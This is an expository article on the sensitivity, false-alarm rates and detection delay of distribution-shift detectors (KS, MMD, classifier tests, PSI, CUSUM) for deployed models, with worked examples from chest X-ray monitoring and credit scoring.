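# Sensitivity and false-alarm rates of shift detectors on benchmarks and in real deployments

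## How shift detectors work and how their errors are counted

A shift detector is a statistical procedure that compares the data a deployed model receives now with data from an earlier period, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance is likely to produce. Its main appeal is that it needs no outcome labels. A bank that grants a loan based on a credit score may wait a year to learn whether the customer defaults. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes how banks meanwhile compare their current customers with those used to build the scorecard. Hospitals may wait weeks or months after an X-ray for a diagnosis, according to *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024). Paying people to label images just to check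 a model is also expensive.

A shift detector can miss a real shift or raise an alarm when nothing has changed. How often it makes each error depends on the method, the data researchers tested it on, and the unit in which they counted errors.

### One week at a hospital

In this example, a hospital runs a model on every chest X-ray. For each image, the model gives a probability for each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. This is close to the set-up of Kore and colleagues, who worked with 239,235 radiographs from a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, but the weekly schedule and round numbers here are only for illustration.

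The hospital picks its reference data, say 2,000 images from the months in which staff validated the model. Every Sunday night it collects the week's 500 or so images as the monitoring window. If the reference is fixed and comes from summer, every winter looks like a shift. A reference that moves forward in time avoids some of this, but it also takes in slow changes, so a drift that takes two years may never trigger an alarm. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) lists both kinds, along with references that grow as data arrive and references kept only in the form of a model trained on the old data.

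An image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 50,000 values, and many two-sample tests lose power badly in that many dimensions. So the next step reduces each image to fewer numbers. Kore and colleagues either passed images through an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it), which gave 512 numbers per image, or used the model's own 14 outputs. A detector cannot pick up a shift that affects only the information discarded in this step. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* by altering image representations only in directions outside the 64 components that their monitor kept. The monitor raised no alarm in six attempts.

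From the reduced data the hospital computes a test statistic, a single number that measures how different the two samples are. It can judge whether that number is unusually large with a permutation test. It pools all 2,500 images, splits them at random into groups of 2,000 and 500, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this 999 times. The share of results at least as large as the real one (counting the real one itself) is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both samples came from the same source. If the p-value falls below a threshold, by convention often 0.05, the detector raises an alarm, and someone has to investigate the cause. The test assumes that the images are interchangeable, which is doubtful when, for example, one patient has five X-rays in a week.

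### Five common detectors

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test handles one variable at a time. It measures the largest gap between that variable's cumulative distributions in the two samples. The hospital needs 14 tests for its 14 outputs. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, limited the joint false-alarm rate with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For the hospital, the corrected threshold is 0.05/14, or about 0.0036.

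Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) tests all the numbers together. A kernel function scores how similar any two images are, and the statistic compares the average similarity within each sample to the average similarity between the two samples. It is near zero when the samples come from the same distribution.

A classifier two-sample test checks whether a classifier can tell new cases from reference cases. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, label the reference cases 0 and the new cases 1, shuffle them, train a classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If nothing has shifted, the accuracy should be near 50%; with 200 held-out cases, anything above roughly 56% is significant at the 5% level. Cases used to train the classifier can't be used for the test.

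Black-box shift detection (BBSD) applies such a test to the deployed model's outputs rather than to the images. Lipton, Wang and Smola proved in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) that the distribution of predictions changes if and only if the frequency of the diseases changes. The proof assumes that each disease's appearance stays the same, that the training data contained every disease, and that the model's confusion matrix (the table of true against predicted classes) is invertible. The guarantee does not hold outside those conditions, but Rabanser and colleagues found that the method still did well on many other shifts.

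The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring. The analyst sorts one variable into bins, writes qⱼ for the share of reference cases in bin j and pⱼ for the share of new cases, and computes

PSI = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(pⱼ / qⱼ).

*Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the usual rule of thumb: a value below 0.1 means a very slight change, 0.1 to 0.2 a minor one, and above 0.2 a significant one. The rule does not account for sample size. Du Pisanie and colleagues concede that such rules are hard to justify statistically, but they also have reservations about p-values, because very large samples make trivial differences statistically significant.

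The fixed threshold can understate a large change, as a hypothetical example from Lipton and colleagues shows. Their pneumonia model flags 0.1% of patients in the autumn and 5% in a week of January. With two bins, flagged and not flagged, the PSI of that fiftyfold rise is 0.19, which the rule classes as a minor change. A significance test would easily detect the rise, because a week's window of 500 images would contain 25 flagged patients, compared with the usual one every two weeks.

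### Kinds of shift

Let x be the model's input and y the true diagnosis. Under covariate shift, the mix of x changes but the probability of disease given x does not. For example, a hospital that starts to X-ray more elderly patients may see more scarred lungs, but a given image still implies the same chance of pneumonia. Under prevalence shift, which Lipton and colleagues call label shift, the frequency of y changes but the appearance of each disease does not, as in a winter outbreak. The same cough then implies a higher chance of pneumonia than it did in August, so a model that learned the August odds will underestimate that chance.

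A subgroup shift is a change in the proportions of patient or case types. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, give the example of a screening tool for diabetic eye disease that a manufacturer validated on a diverse population but that is then used mainly in hospitals serving one ethnic group. Each retinal image looks ordinary, so outlier detection software finds nothing, even though the collection as a whole has changed. An acquisition shift is a change in how the data are captured, such as when a hospital replaces its X-ray machine. These categories overlap. Koch and colleagues simulated a drop in image quality, which is an acquisition shift, by keeping only the poorest usable images in their archive, which changed the mix of images as a subgroup shift does.

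Shifts also differ in their timing. Hinder and colleagues distinguish abrupt changes from gradual ones and from recurring ones such as seasons.

All of these detectors use only x, or outputs computed from x, so they can't detect a change that affects only the correct labels. For example, if clinicians adopt a stricter definition of a disease, some images should be labeled differently even though the images haven't changed.

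### What an alarm means

An alarm indicates a difference in the data, which does not necessarily make the model's predictions worse. Badea and colleagues changed the internal representations of chest X-rays in directions that the model's final layer ignores, so all 18 outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. A monitor on the representations raised an alarm in all six trials, and a monitor on five of the outputs raised none. Both monitors worked correctly, since the representations had changed. In a less artificial case, Rabanser and colleagues split a set of object photographs by viewing angle. The detector told the halves apart, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer.

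In the retinal archive of Koch and colleagues, the grading model caught between 50% and 79% of the patients who needed referral, depending on their ethnic group. If a hospital's mix of patients moved towards the worst-served group, the model would miss more disease even though it hadn't changed. A detector can't tell this kind of shift from a harmless one without further information, so it makes sense to respond to an alarm by investigating, and often by labelling some new data.

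### Sensitivity, false alarms and delay

Sensitivity, also called detection rate or power, is the probability that a detector raises an alarm when a shift of a stated kind and size is present. A sensitivity figure applies only to that kind of shift at that size. Koch and colleagues estimate it by repeatedly drawing samples from the shifted and unshifted data and calculating the share of draws that produce an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when nothing has shifted. They estimate it the same way, but draw both samples from the unshifted data.

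That last procedure gives a false-alarm rate per test. Someone who has to answer the alarms cares more about the rate per day, or the chance of any false alarm in a whole monitoring run. The table shows three monitors for the X-ray model whose makers could all truthfully claim a false-alarm rate of 5%. The calculations assume independent tests.

| Unit of the 5% | Schedule | False-alarm rate per test | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year | Mean time to the first false alarm |
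|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per test | One test a week | 5% | 93% | 20 weeks |
| Per day | 14 tests a day, one per output | 0.37% | Almost 100% | 20 days |
| Per one-year run | One test a week | 0.1% | 5% | About 19 years |

The first and third monitors run on the same schedule, but the first raises fifty times as many false alarms. The third monitor's stricter threshold also makes it miss more real shifts. In practice, neighbouring weeks resemble each other, as do the outputs of one model, so the tests are not independent and the true figures differ from these.

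The last column gives a version of the average run length, or ARL0, which is the mean number of observations or tests before a false alarm while the process is assumed to be unchanged, or "in control". For independent tests at the 5% level, it is 20 tests. The units are easy to confuse, since 20 weekly tests of 500 images each are also 10,000 images. ARL0 is better suited to methods that carry evidence over from one window to the next, such as CUSUM charts, because their false-alarm rate per test isn't constant.

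Detection delay is the number of cases or days between the start of a shift and the first alarm after it. Part of the delay comes from the schedule. If weekly windows close on Sundays and a new scanner goes into use on a Saturday, that Sunday's window still consists mostly of old images, and the first window with only new ones closes a week later. The rest depends on sensitivity. A monitor that catches a given shift in 25% of weekly windows takes four weeks on average to raise an alarm, if the shift lasts and the windows are independent. It misses three out of four such shifts that last only one week. Larger windows raise sensitivity but take longer to fill. Kore and colleagues note that collecting 4,000 new chest X-rays may take a large provider days and a small one months.

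Estimates of these rates can be very imprecise. Badea and colleagues ran each of their monitors on 30 pairs of clean windows and got one or two false alarms from each. Two in 30 is 7%, close to the nominal 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 22%.

### Where the figures come from

Counting misses and false alarms requires knowing when the shift began, how large it was, and whether the "unshifted" data really were unshifted. Statistical theory takes these facts as given. Its results are exact, but they apply to real data only to the extent that its assumptions hold, and these usually include independence between cases.

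In most benchmark experiments, researchers create the shift themselves by adding noise to images or removing part of a class, so they know its size and when it starts. They can be less sure that the original data contain no shift. Rabanser and colleagues ran their detector on the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers had long treated as randomly split, and found a shift between the two sets. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right.

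Resampled archives contain real patient data, but the shift is artificial. Researchers create it by changing which cases go into the new sample, for example by replacing 10% of the sample with men. They know the proportion they changed, but other characteristics of the sample may change with it. Kore and colleagues point out that a sample with more pneumonia will also have more lung opacity, and they tracked such side effects. Drawing cases at random also discards their timing, so the results provide little information about seasonal changes or returning patients.

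Records in time order contain natural shifts, which have causes outside the study, such as an epidemic or a new scanner. The start and size of these shifts can be unclear. COVID-19 reached the hospitals in Mississauga in March 2020, but its characteristic lung patterns spread over weeks, and patients with other illnesses stayed away in the same period, so there were two shifts with no sharp start and no agreed size. Choosing the in-control period also takes judgement. An alarm three weeks before the official date may be a false alarm or an early detection, and it is often impossible to tell which from the records.

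Reports from deployed systems use the most realistic data, but they have the least information about which shifts really occurred. Staff can sometimes trace an alarm to a changed setting or a new clinic, which gives a rough idea of how many alarms were useful. Sensitivity is much harder to estimate because staff rarely look for missed shifts in weeks without an alarm.

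## The theory of a single test: how many samples a shift requires

Statistical theory gives the sensitivity of a single comparison before any deployment data exist. The calculation requires a specified shift, a false-alarm rate, and the sizes of both samples, and it assumes that the cases are independent.

### A recorded group that grows from 50% to 55%

Half of a hospital's X-ray patients were women when staff validated the model, and the share then rises to 55%. The hospital records sex, so it can compare the two shares directly. The standard formula for two proportions gives the number of patients it needs on each side:

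n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate per test and the 0.84 to 80% sensitivity. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.55, n is about 1,560. A service that takes 500 images a week needs more than three weeks to collect that many, and longer if patients return, since a second image of the same patient adds no information about the share of women.

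The shift is squared in the denominator, so detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many patients. This is because chance variation in a share shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Detecting a rise to 60% takes about 385 patients per side, a rise to 52.5% takes 6,270, and a rise to 51% takes 39,200.

A one-point rise is much easier to detect in a rare group. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 patients per side, because a share near zero varies less by chance than a share near one half. For a variable with several categories, *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) shows that the sensitivity of a chi-square test against a fixed reference depends on n × Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ)² / qⱼ, where n is the sample size, qⱼ is the reference share of category j and pⱼ is its current true share. The formula again uses the squared shift,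 and dividing by qⱼ gives extra weight to rare categories.

A larger reference helps only up to a point, because chance variation comes from both samples, in proportion to 1/n + 1/m. With 500 new patients and 2,000 in the reference, the hospital would detect the rise to 55% about 52% of the time. An unlimited reference would raise that only to 61%. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, found the same pattern when they shifted a normally distributed variable by a quarter of a standard deviation and tested for the change with the PSI. Sensitivity was 32% with 200 cases on each side, between 47% and 50% with 200 on one side and 1,000 on the other, and 96% with 1,000 on both. Their individual figures are rough, since one drops from 73% to 67% when a sample grows from 600 to 800.

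### Hidden groups and partly affected samples

Suppose instead that the hospital does not record group membership and has to infer it from the images. A classifier with 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity labels 50% of patients as members when the true share is 50%, and 0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 52.5% when the true share is 55%. The measured change is half the true change, so the number of patients needed per side rises from 1,560 to about 6,270.

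The visible change is the true change multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). A classifier that is right 90% of the time in both groups raises the required sample size only to about 2,450, but one that is right 60% of the time raises it to 39,200. This matters for BBSD because a pneumonia model's outputs are unlikely to identify a group well if the model wasn't trained to recognise it.

A change that affects only some of the cases is diluted in a similar way. Rabanser and colleagues altered 10%, 50% or all of the images in their shifted samples. If a fault moves some image feature by one standard deviation in every image, a comparison of averages needs about 16 images per side for 80% sensitivity. If the fault affects one image in ten, the average moves by only a tenth of a standard deviation, and the comparison needs about 1,640 per side. Faults that produce values absent from the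 reference data are an exception, since a simple outlier check can detect a single entirely black X-ray among any number of normal images.

### What a KS test can pick up

The two-sample KS test raises an alarm at the 5% level when the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sample sizes. This threshold is 0.086 with 500 cases in each sample and 0.030 with 4,000. The next table compares these thresholds with the gaps that some shifts would produce in unlimited data.

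| Shift | True gap | 500 per side (critical gap 0.086) | 4,000 per side (critical gap 0.030) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A normally distributed output moves by 0.25 standard deviations | 0.099 | Above | Above |
| The same output moves by 0.1 standard deviations | 0.040 | Below | Above |
| One image in ten moves by 1 standard deviation | 0.038 | Below | Above |
| A group grows from 50% to 55%, and the output separates it perfectly | 0.050 | Below | Above |
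| The same, but the best cut-off on the output has 75% sensitivity and specificity | 0.025 | Below | Below |

When the true gap equals the critical gap, the test raises an alarm in about half of all samples, or slightly more. A shift marked "above" therefore has a better than even chance of triggering an alarm, and a shift below the critical gap still triggers one occasionally. The last two rows follow from the fact that no output can show a gap larger than 0.05 when five patients in a hundred change group.

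The table is for a test of one variable. If a hospital tests all 14 outputs and applies the Bonferroni correction, the critical gaps rise to about 0.11 and 0.04. With 500 images per side, even the first shift in the table is then smaller than the critical gap.

### Why many dimensions cost sensitivity

A test that can detect many kinds of change needs a larger sample than a test designed for one. A comparison of averages needs about 250 cases per side to detect a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation with 80% sensitivity. Karasan and Hekimoğlu's PSI test reached only 57% with 400. The PSI can also detect a change in the shape of the distribution, which a comparison of averages may miss, but with ten bins it adds up chance variation in nine independent directions.

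A test that combines many features also needs more cases if only one of them has shifted. Suppose its statistic adds up the squared differences in average over all features, with each difference measured in units of its chance variation. Every feature then contributes noise, but only the shifted one contributes signal. With 100 independent features, the test needs about five times as many cases as a test on the shifted feature alone. With 512, the number Kore and colleagues took from their autoencoder, it needs about eleven times as many. Separate tests of the 512 features with a Bonferroni correction would need only about three times as many, but they do worse than the combined test if the shift is spread thinly over all 512.

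Some statisticians believed that MMD and related distance-based tests avoided this problem. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, trace the belief partly to the correct result that, for a given number of cases, the upper limit on the error in estimating MMD does not depend on the number of dimensions. But the true MMD can shrink as dimensions are added, which can make it harder for a test to distinguish from zero.

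Reddi and colleagues also found a problem in how earlier experiments compared sensitivity across dimensions. Some researchers took two round Gaussian clouds of points and moved the centre of one by one unit in every dimension, so the total shift grew with the number of dimensions and sensitivity barely fell. Others moved it by one unit in the first dimension only, and sensitivity fell fast. Reddi and colleagues argue that a fair comparison keeps the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how distinguishable two distributions are, constant as dimensions are added. For these clouds, it stays constant only in the second design.

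For that case they derive an approximate value for the squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel:

MMD² ≈ ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / [e σ² (d + 2)]

The numerator is the squared distance between the centres, σ is the standard deviation within each cloud, and d is the number of dimensions. The formula assumes that the analyst sets the kernel's width to the median distance between cases, a common default that Rabanser and colleagues also used. From 10 to 1,000 dimensions, the squared MMD falls by a factor of about 84. Chance variation in the statistic falls too, but more slowly, so sensitivity drops. A much narrower kernel makes the squared MMD fall exponentially with dimension. The median rule also leads to an exponential fall when a Laplace kernel is used on data from Laplace distributions, and a wider kernel does better in that case.

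These are calculations and simulations for a few simple distributions, and Reddi and colleagues left a general proof to future work. Five years later, *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) still described the behaviour of such tests in high dimensions as largely unexplored.

Whether their fair comparison suits a hospital depends on the shift. A new scanner may change almost every pixel, in which case a sharper image contains more evidence of the change, and sensitivity need not fall as pixels are added. A rise in the number of patients with pacemakers changes a small part of a few images, so the calculations give good reason to expect a test on raw pixels to detect it poorly.

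### What reduction gains and what it discards

Reducing each image to a few numbers removes most of the noise, and works best if those numbers retain the shift. A model's outputs have an advantage when the frequency of a disease changes, because training has already concentrated the evidence for that disease into one number. The reduction also has a practical benefit, because the computation MMD requires grows with the square of the sample size, and Rabanser and colleagues ran it on no more than 1,000 new images.

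The reduction can discard the shift. Rabanser and colleagues compressed images to 32 numbers with several methods. One of these, principal components analysis, retained roughly 80% of the variance in a standard set of small colour photographs. They acknowledge that it is easy to construct a shift that disappears in the compression, but speculate that such a shift is exceedingly unlikely to arise unintentionally.

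A monitor that uses only a model's yes-or-no predictions can miss a harmful shift, however large the sample. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients are ill in each of two groups. In the first group, the model flags 90 of the ill patients and 10 healthy ones. In the second, it flags 60 of the ill and 40 healthy ones. If a hospital's patients change entirely from the first group to the second, the share of patients flagged stays at 10%, while the share of ill patients the model misses rises from 10% to 40%. The model's underlying probabilities might differ between the groups, which is a good reason to monitor those instead.

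A classifier two-sample test learns its own reduction, so it can in principle find whichever feature has changed, but this learning uses up data. In the version that Rabanser and colleagues describe, half the cases train the classifier and half test it. For the rise from 50% to 55% women, the best possible rule is to guess "new" for every woman and "reference" for every man, which is 52.5% accurate. Distinguishing that from 50% with 80% sensitivity takes about 2,470 held-out cases in total. With the training half included, the hospital needs about 2,470 cases per side, compared with 1,560 for the direct comparison. This assumes that the classifier finds the best rule, which it may not do in practice.

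How much a reduction gains or loses on real images has to be measured. Koch and colleagues measured detection rates at different sample sizes for retinal images, and Kore and colleagues did so for chest X-rays.

### The PSI when nothing has shifted

Practitioners use fixed thresholds for the population stability index (PSI), 0.1 and either 0.2 or 0.25, without reference to false-alarm or missed-detection rates, as Yurdakul noted in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (2018).

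The average PSI in the absence of a shift takes only a few steps to derive. As before, qⱼ and pⱼ are the shares of reference and new cases in bin j. With no shift, both are estimates of one true share, πⱼ. If they are close together, ln(pⱼ/qⱼ) is approximately (pⱼ − qⱼ)/πⱼ, and therefore

PSI ≈ Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ)² / πⱼ.

With n new cases and m reference cases, the average of (pⱼ − qⱼ)² is πⱼ(1 − πⱼ)(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by πⱼ leaves (1 − πⱼ)(1/n + 1/m), and since the shares πⱼ add up to 1, the sum over B bins is

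average PSI ≈ (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m).

With no shift, the population stability index (PSI) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by (1/n + 1/m), where B is the number of bins, n the number of new cases and m the number of reference cases. Its average is therefore about (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m). With ten bins, 50 new cases and a very large reference, this formula gives 9/50, or 0.18. Karasan and Hekimoğlu ran 10,000 simulations with ten bins and got an average PSI of 0.0183. This is close to the 0.0180 that the formula gives for 500 new cases and a very large reference. They describe the simulation as having 500 cases on each side, but the formula would then give 0.036.

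In the table below, the second and third columns are calculated from the formula, assuming ten bins and a very large reference. The last two come from simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, who used a million data sets per entry and a threshold of 0.25.

| New cases | Average PSI with no shift | Critical value at the 5% level | PSI of 0.25 or more with no shift | PSI of 0.25 or more when the true value is 0.1 |
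|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.045 | 0.085 | Under 0.01% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.034 | Under 0.01% | 0.03% |

With 50 cases, the fixed threshold often produces false alarms, and checking many variables over many days produces more of them. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, recorded PSI alarms on all 30 days of a simulation without drift. As the sample grows, the same threshold almost never raises an alarm at a true PSI of 0.1. That is a fairly large change. For example, five of ten equal bins might each grow from 10% to 13% of cases while the other five each shrink to 7%. Potgieter and colleagues count this as a second fault, but it is one only if the user wants to know about a change of that size. Someone who cares only about true values above 0.25 would want no alarm, and for that person the fixed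 threshold works well in large samples.

The chi-square formula also underestimates how often small samples produce a large PSI. For 50 cases and ten bins, it predicts a PSI of at least 0.25 in about 19% of samples, compared with 23.6% in simulation. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 cases on each side and at least 5 expected cases in every bin. An empty bin makes the PSI infinite, and with 50 cases and ten equal bins, about one window in twenty has an empty bin. Potgieter and colleagues leave such bins out of the sum. Instead of using the formula, du Pisanie and colleagues draw many samples of the right size from the reference shares, compute the statistic each time, and take the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

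### Differences too small to matter

A critical value that adjusts for sample size has the opposite problem because it approaches zero as the sample grows. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers were 50% male when it built its scorecard and are now 50.5% male. With 100,000 customers in each sample, a KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so the bank would conclude that its population has changed. Their calculation treats the original 50% as exact. Allowing for chance variation in both samples raises the p-value to about 2.5%, which would still trigger an alarm at the 5% level. Few bankers would rebuild a scorecard over half a percentage point, and a bank that scores millions of customers a month can detect much smaller changes.

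One option is to measure the size of the change instead of its significance. Du Pisanie and colleagues divide the change in each category's share by √(qⱼ(1 − qⱼ)), take a weighted average over the categories, and suggest that values above 0.1 are of practical importance. The change in the bank's customers scores 0.01. This works for large samples, but in small ones the measure can exceed its threshold by chance, as PSI can with a fixed threshold. With 50 customers and two equally common categories, this would happen nearly half the time.

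Potgieter and colleagues combine the two ideas. The user chooses a tolerance δ, the largest acceptable change in any category's share. The test raises its most serious alarm only if the data would be surprising even under the worst shift within that tolerance. For the bank, a tolerance of two percentage points means that the true share of men could be anywhere from 48% to 52%. With 100,000 new customers, the test raises this alarm only if the observed share is above about 52.3% or below about 47.7%, so 50.5% is well within the limits. With 500 customers, chance variation is larger, and the upper limit rises to about 55.7%.

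Tolerating small shifts makes a test less sensitive. Against a fixed reference, an ordinary test needs about 780 new customers to detect a rise from 50% to 55% 80% of the time. A test with a two-point tolerance needs about 1,710, because only the three points beyond the tolerance count towards an alarm.

The benefit also depends on how the user sets the tolerance δ. Potgieter and colleagues recommend a multiple of the standard error, which is the typical chance variation in a category's share of the sample. The standard error shrinks as the sample grows. In their example with 10,000 borrowers and 20 equal categories, the tolerance is about 15 borrowers per category, or 0.15 percentage points. With a million borrowers it would be 0.015 points. The test would then flag trivial changes in very large samples, much as an ordinary test does. To avoid that, the user has to fix the tolerance in percentage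 points, based on how a change would affect the model's results.

Potgieter and colleagues give banks a way to calculate how far a tolerated shift could move their default rate. If the default rate within each category stays the same and no category's share moves by more than δ, the portfolio's average default rate can't move by more than δ times the sum of the categories' default rates. For five categories with default rates of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, a tolerance of two percentage points limits the change to 0.62 percentage points. A hospital can make a similar estimate if it knows how well its model works in each group. Koch and colleagues found sensitivities of 79% in the best-served ethnic group and 50% in the worst-served. At those rates, moving five in every hundred patients who need referral from the first group to the second would add about 1.5 missed cases.

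## The theory of continuous monitoring: false alarms over time and delay to detection

A hospital that monitors a model repeats its test every day or week for years. If the batches are independent, the average run length (the expected number of tests up to and including the first false alarm) is 1 divided by the false-alarm rate per test, or 20 tests at the 5% level. At this level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days of daily testing is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

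Individual runs vary widely around the average. Half of such monitors raise a false alarm within the first 14 days, while about one in twenty goes 58 days without one. A hospital willing to investigate an average of one false alarm a year needs a daily rate of 1/365, or 0.27%. At that rate, it has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in any given year.

This arithmetic requires a constant false-alarm rate, which a long average run does not guarantee. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, note that a detector can often stop early and still have a long average run if its other runs are long enough. For example, if a detector raised a false alarm on the first image half the time and after 10,000 images the other half, its average run would be about 5,000 images.

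### The CUSUM chart

Four weekly results that each fall just short of the threshold are together good evidence of a shift, but a monitor that tests each week separately never combines them. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which does combine them. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a review of the theory, explains how it works.

The CUSUM chart requires two distributions, f₀ for the data before the change and f₁ for the data after it. Each new case x gets a score, ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)], which is positive if the case is more likely under f₁. The analyst adds the score to a running sum, resets the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold b.

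Suppose a hospital measures the brightness of each X-ray in standard deviations from the reference mean, and wants to detect a rise of one standard deviation. For normally distributed brightness the score is then x − 0.5. Six images might give these values:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Score | −0.2 | −1.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1.5 |
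| Running sum | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 |

The average score is −0.5 before the change, so the sum keeps returning to zero, and +0.5 afterwards, so the sum climbs. Without the reset, a year of normal images would leave the sum thousands of points below zero, and it would have to climb all the way back after the new scanner arrived before it could trigger an alarm. With a threshold of b, the average run length (the mean number of images between false alarms) is at least eᵇ, so a threshold of ln 5,000, or about 8.5, guarantees an average of at least 5,000.

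### How short the delay can be

Gary Lorden asked in 1971 which detector has the shortest delay among all those with a required average run length. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work, he was the first to develop a theory for the worst case, meaning the least favourable moment for the change and the least favourable data before it. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that comes when the sum is at zero. Lorden showed that as the required run length grows, no detector's worst-case delay can be much shorter than

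ln(ARL0) / KL,

and that CUSUM achieves this. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one, which is also the average CUSUM score after the change.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula as the evidence needed divided by the evidence from each observation. Its example is a monitor that looks for the point where hallucination begins in a language model's text. Each token (a word or part of a word) supplies about 3.5 units of evidence. An average run of 100 tokens before a false alarm requires ln 100, or about 4.6 units, so the formula gives a delay of about 1.3 tokens.

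For a normally distributed variable whose mean moves by δ standard deviations, KL is δ²/2. The third column below applies Lorden's formula with an ARL0 of 5,000. The last column uses a closer approximation for a CUSUM chart whose threshold gives exactly that ARL0.

| Shift in standard deviations | Evidence per image (KL) | Delay from Lorden's formula | Worst-case delay of a CUSUM chart |
|---|---|---|---|
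| 1 | 0.5 | 17 images | 14 images |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 426 images | About 180 images |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | About 1,700 images | About 480 images |

The two columns differ because Lorden's result is a limit for very long runs, and 5,000 images is not a long run when each one carries so little evidence. With a threshold of 8.5, a chart tuned to a shift of 0.1 would run for about a million images before a false alarm. The hospital can lower the threshold to about 3.3 and still average 5,000 images before a false alarm. The figure of 1,700 is therefore not a strict minimum, but the formula correctly shows that small shifts take many images to detect and that making false alarms rarer adds fairly little delay. Raising the average run from 5,000 to 50,000 images adds about 5 images to the chart's delay for the largest shift in the table and about 430 for the smallest.

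The rise from 50% to 55% women in the previous section also provides 0.005 units of evidence per patient. A CUSUM chart would need roughly 480 patients to detect it, or about a week at 500 images a week, while the single test needed 1,560 on each side. Much of the difference arises because the chart's conditions are easier. It treats the original 50% as exact, tests only for a rise, and allows a false alarm every ten weeks.

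### When the distributions are unknown

The formula and the chart both require the hospital to know f₀ and f₁. It rarely knows f₁, because it can't predict how the next scanner will change its images. A CUSUM chart tuned to a shift of 1 standard deviation takes about 580 images to detect a shift of 0.2, compared with 180 for a chart tuned to 0.2. The sum rises steadily only if the true shift is more than half the size the analyst assumed. After a smaller shift, the chart raises an alarm only when a chance run of bright images pushes the sum over the threshold. Assuming too small a shift is safer because it adds less delay. A chart tuned to 0.1 detects a shift of 1 in about 35 images, compared with 14 for a chart tuned to 1.

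One alternative is to recalculate the best-fitting shift after every case and use it in the score. Another is to average over many possible shifts. *Quickest Change Detection* reports that both can match Lorden's formula even when the shift's size is unknown, if the analyst knows f₀ and the new data belong to a known family of distributions, such as normal ones. In general, these methods can't be computed as a simple running sum and need the whole history of the data, so Tze Leung Lai developed versions that use only a sliding window. These methods don't help much with images, because nobody can write down the distribution of images.

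Errors in f₀ affect the false-alarm rate. With 2,000 reference images, the estimated mean brightness is typically off by about 0.022 standard deviations. This error matters for a chart tuned to a shift of 0.1, because its score averages the equivalent of only 0.05 standard deviations below zero. If the estimate is 0.022 too low, the average run before a false alarm falls from 5,000 images to about 2,400, and if it is 0.022 too high, the run rises to about 12,000. So a hospital that wants to detect small shifts needs a large reference set to know even roughly how often its chart will raise false alarms.

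### Window length

Detectors such as MMD avoid these assumptions by comparing a window of recent cases with the reference data, but the analyst has to choose the window's length. The next table compares window lengths for the simplest test, which checks the average brightness in non-overlapping windows against a known reference mean. Each design averages 5,000 images between false alarms, so the false-alarm rate per test is 0.5% for a window of 25 and 10% for a window of 500. The delays assume that the shift starts at the beginning of a window.

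| Design | Mean delay, shift of 1 | Mean delay, shift of 0.2 | Mean delay, shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows of 25 images | 25 | 435 | 1,320 |
| Windows of 100 images | 100 | 209 | 685 |
| Windows of 500 images | 500 | 500 | 602 |
| CUSUM tuned to the shift | 14 | About 180 | About 480 |

No window length is best for all three shifts. The 500-image window does best on the smallest shift, but it delays every alarm, even when the first 20 images would have been enough. The comparison slightly favours the windows, because the CUSUM figures are for the worst case, while the window figures assume that the shift starts at the beginning of a window. A shift that starts mid-window would take longer to detect.

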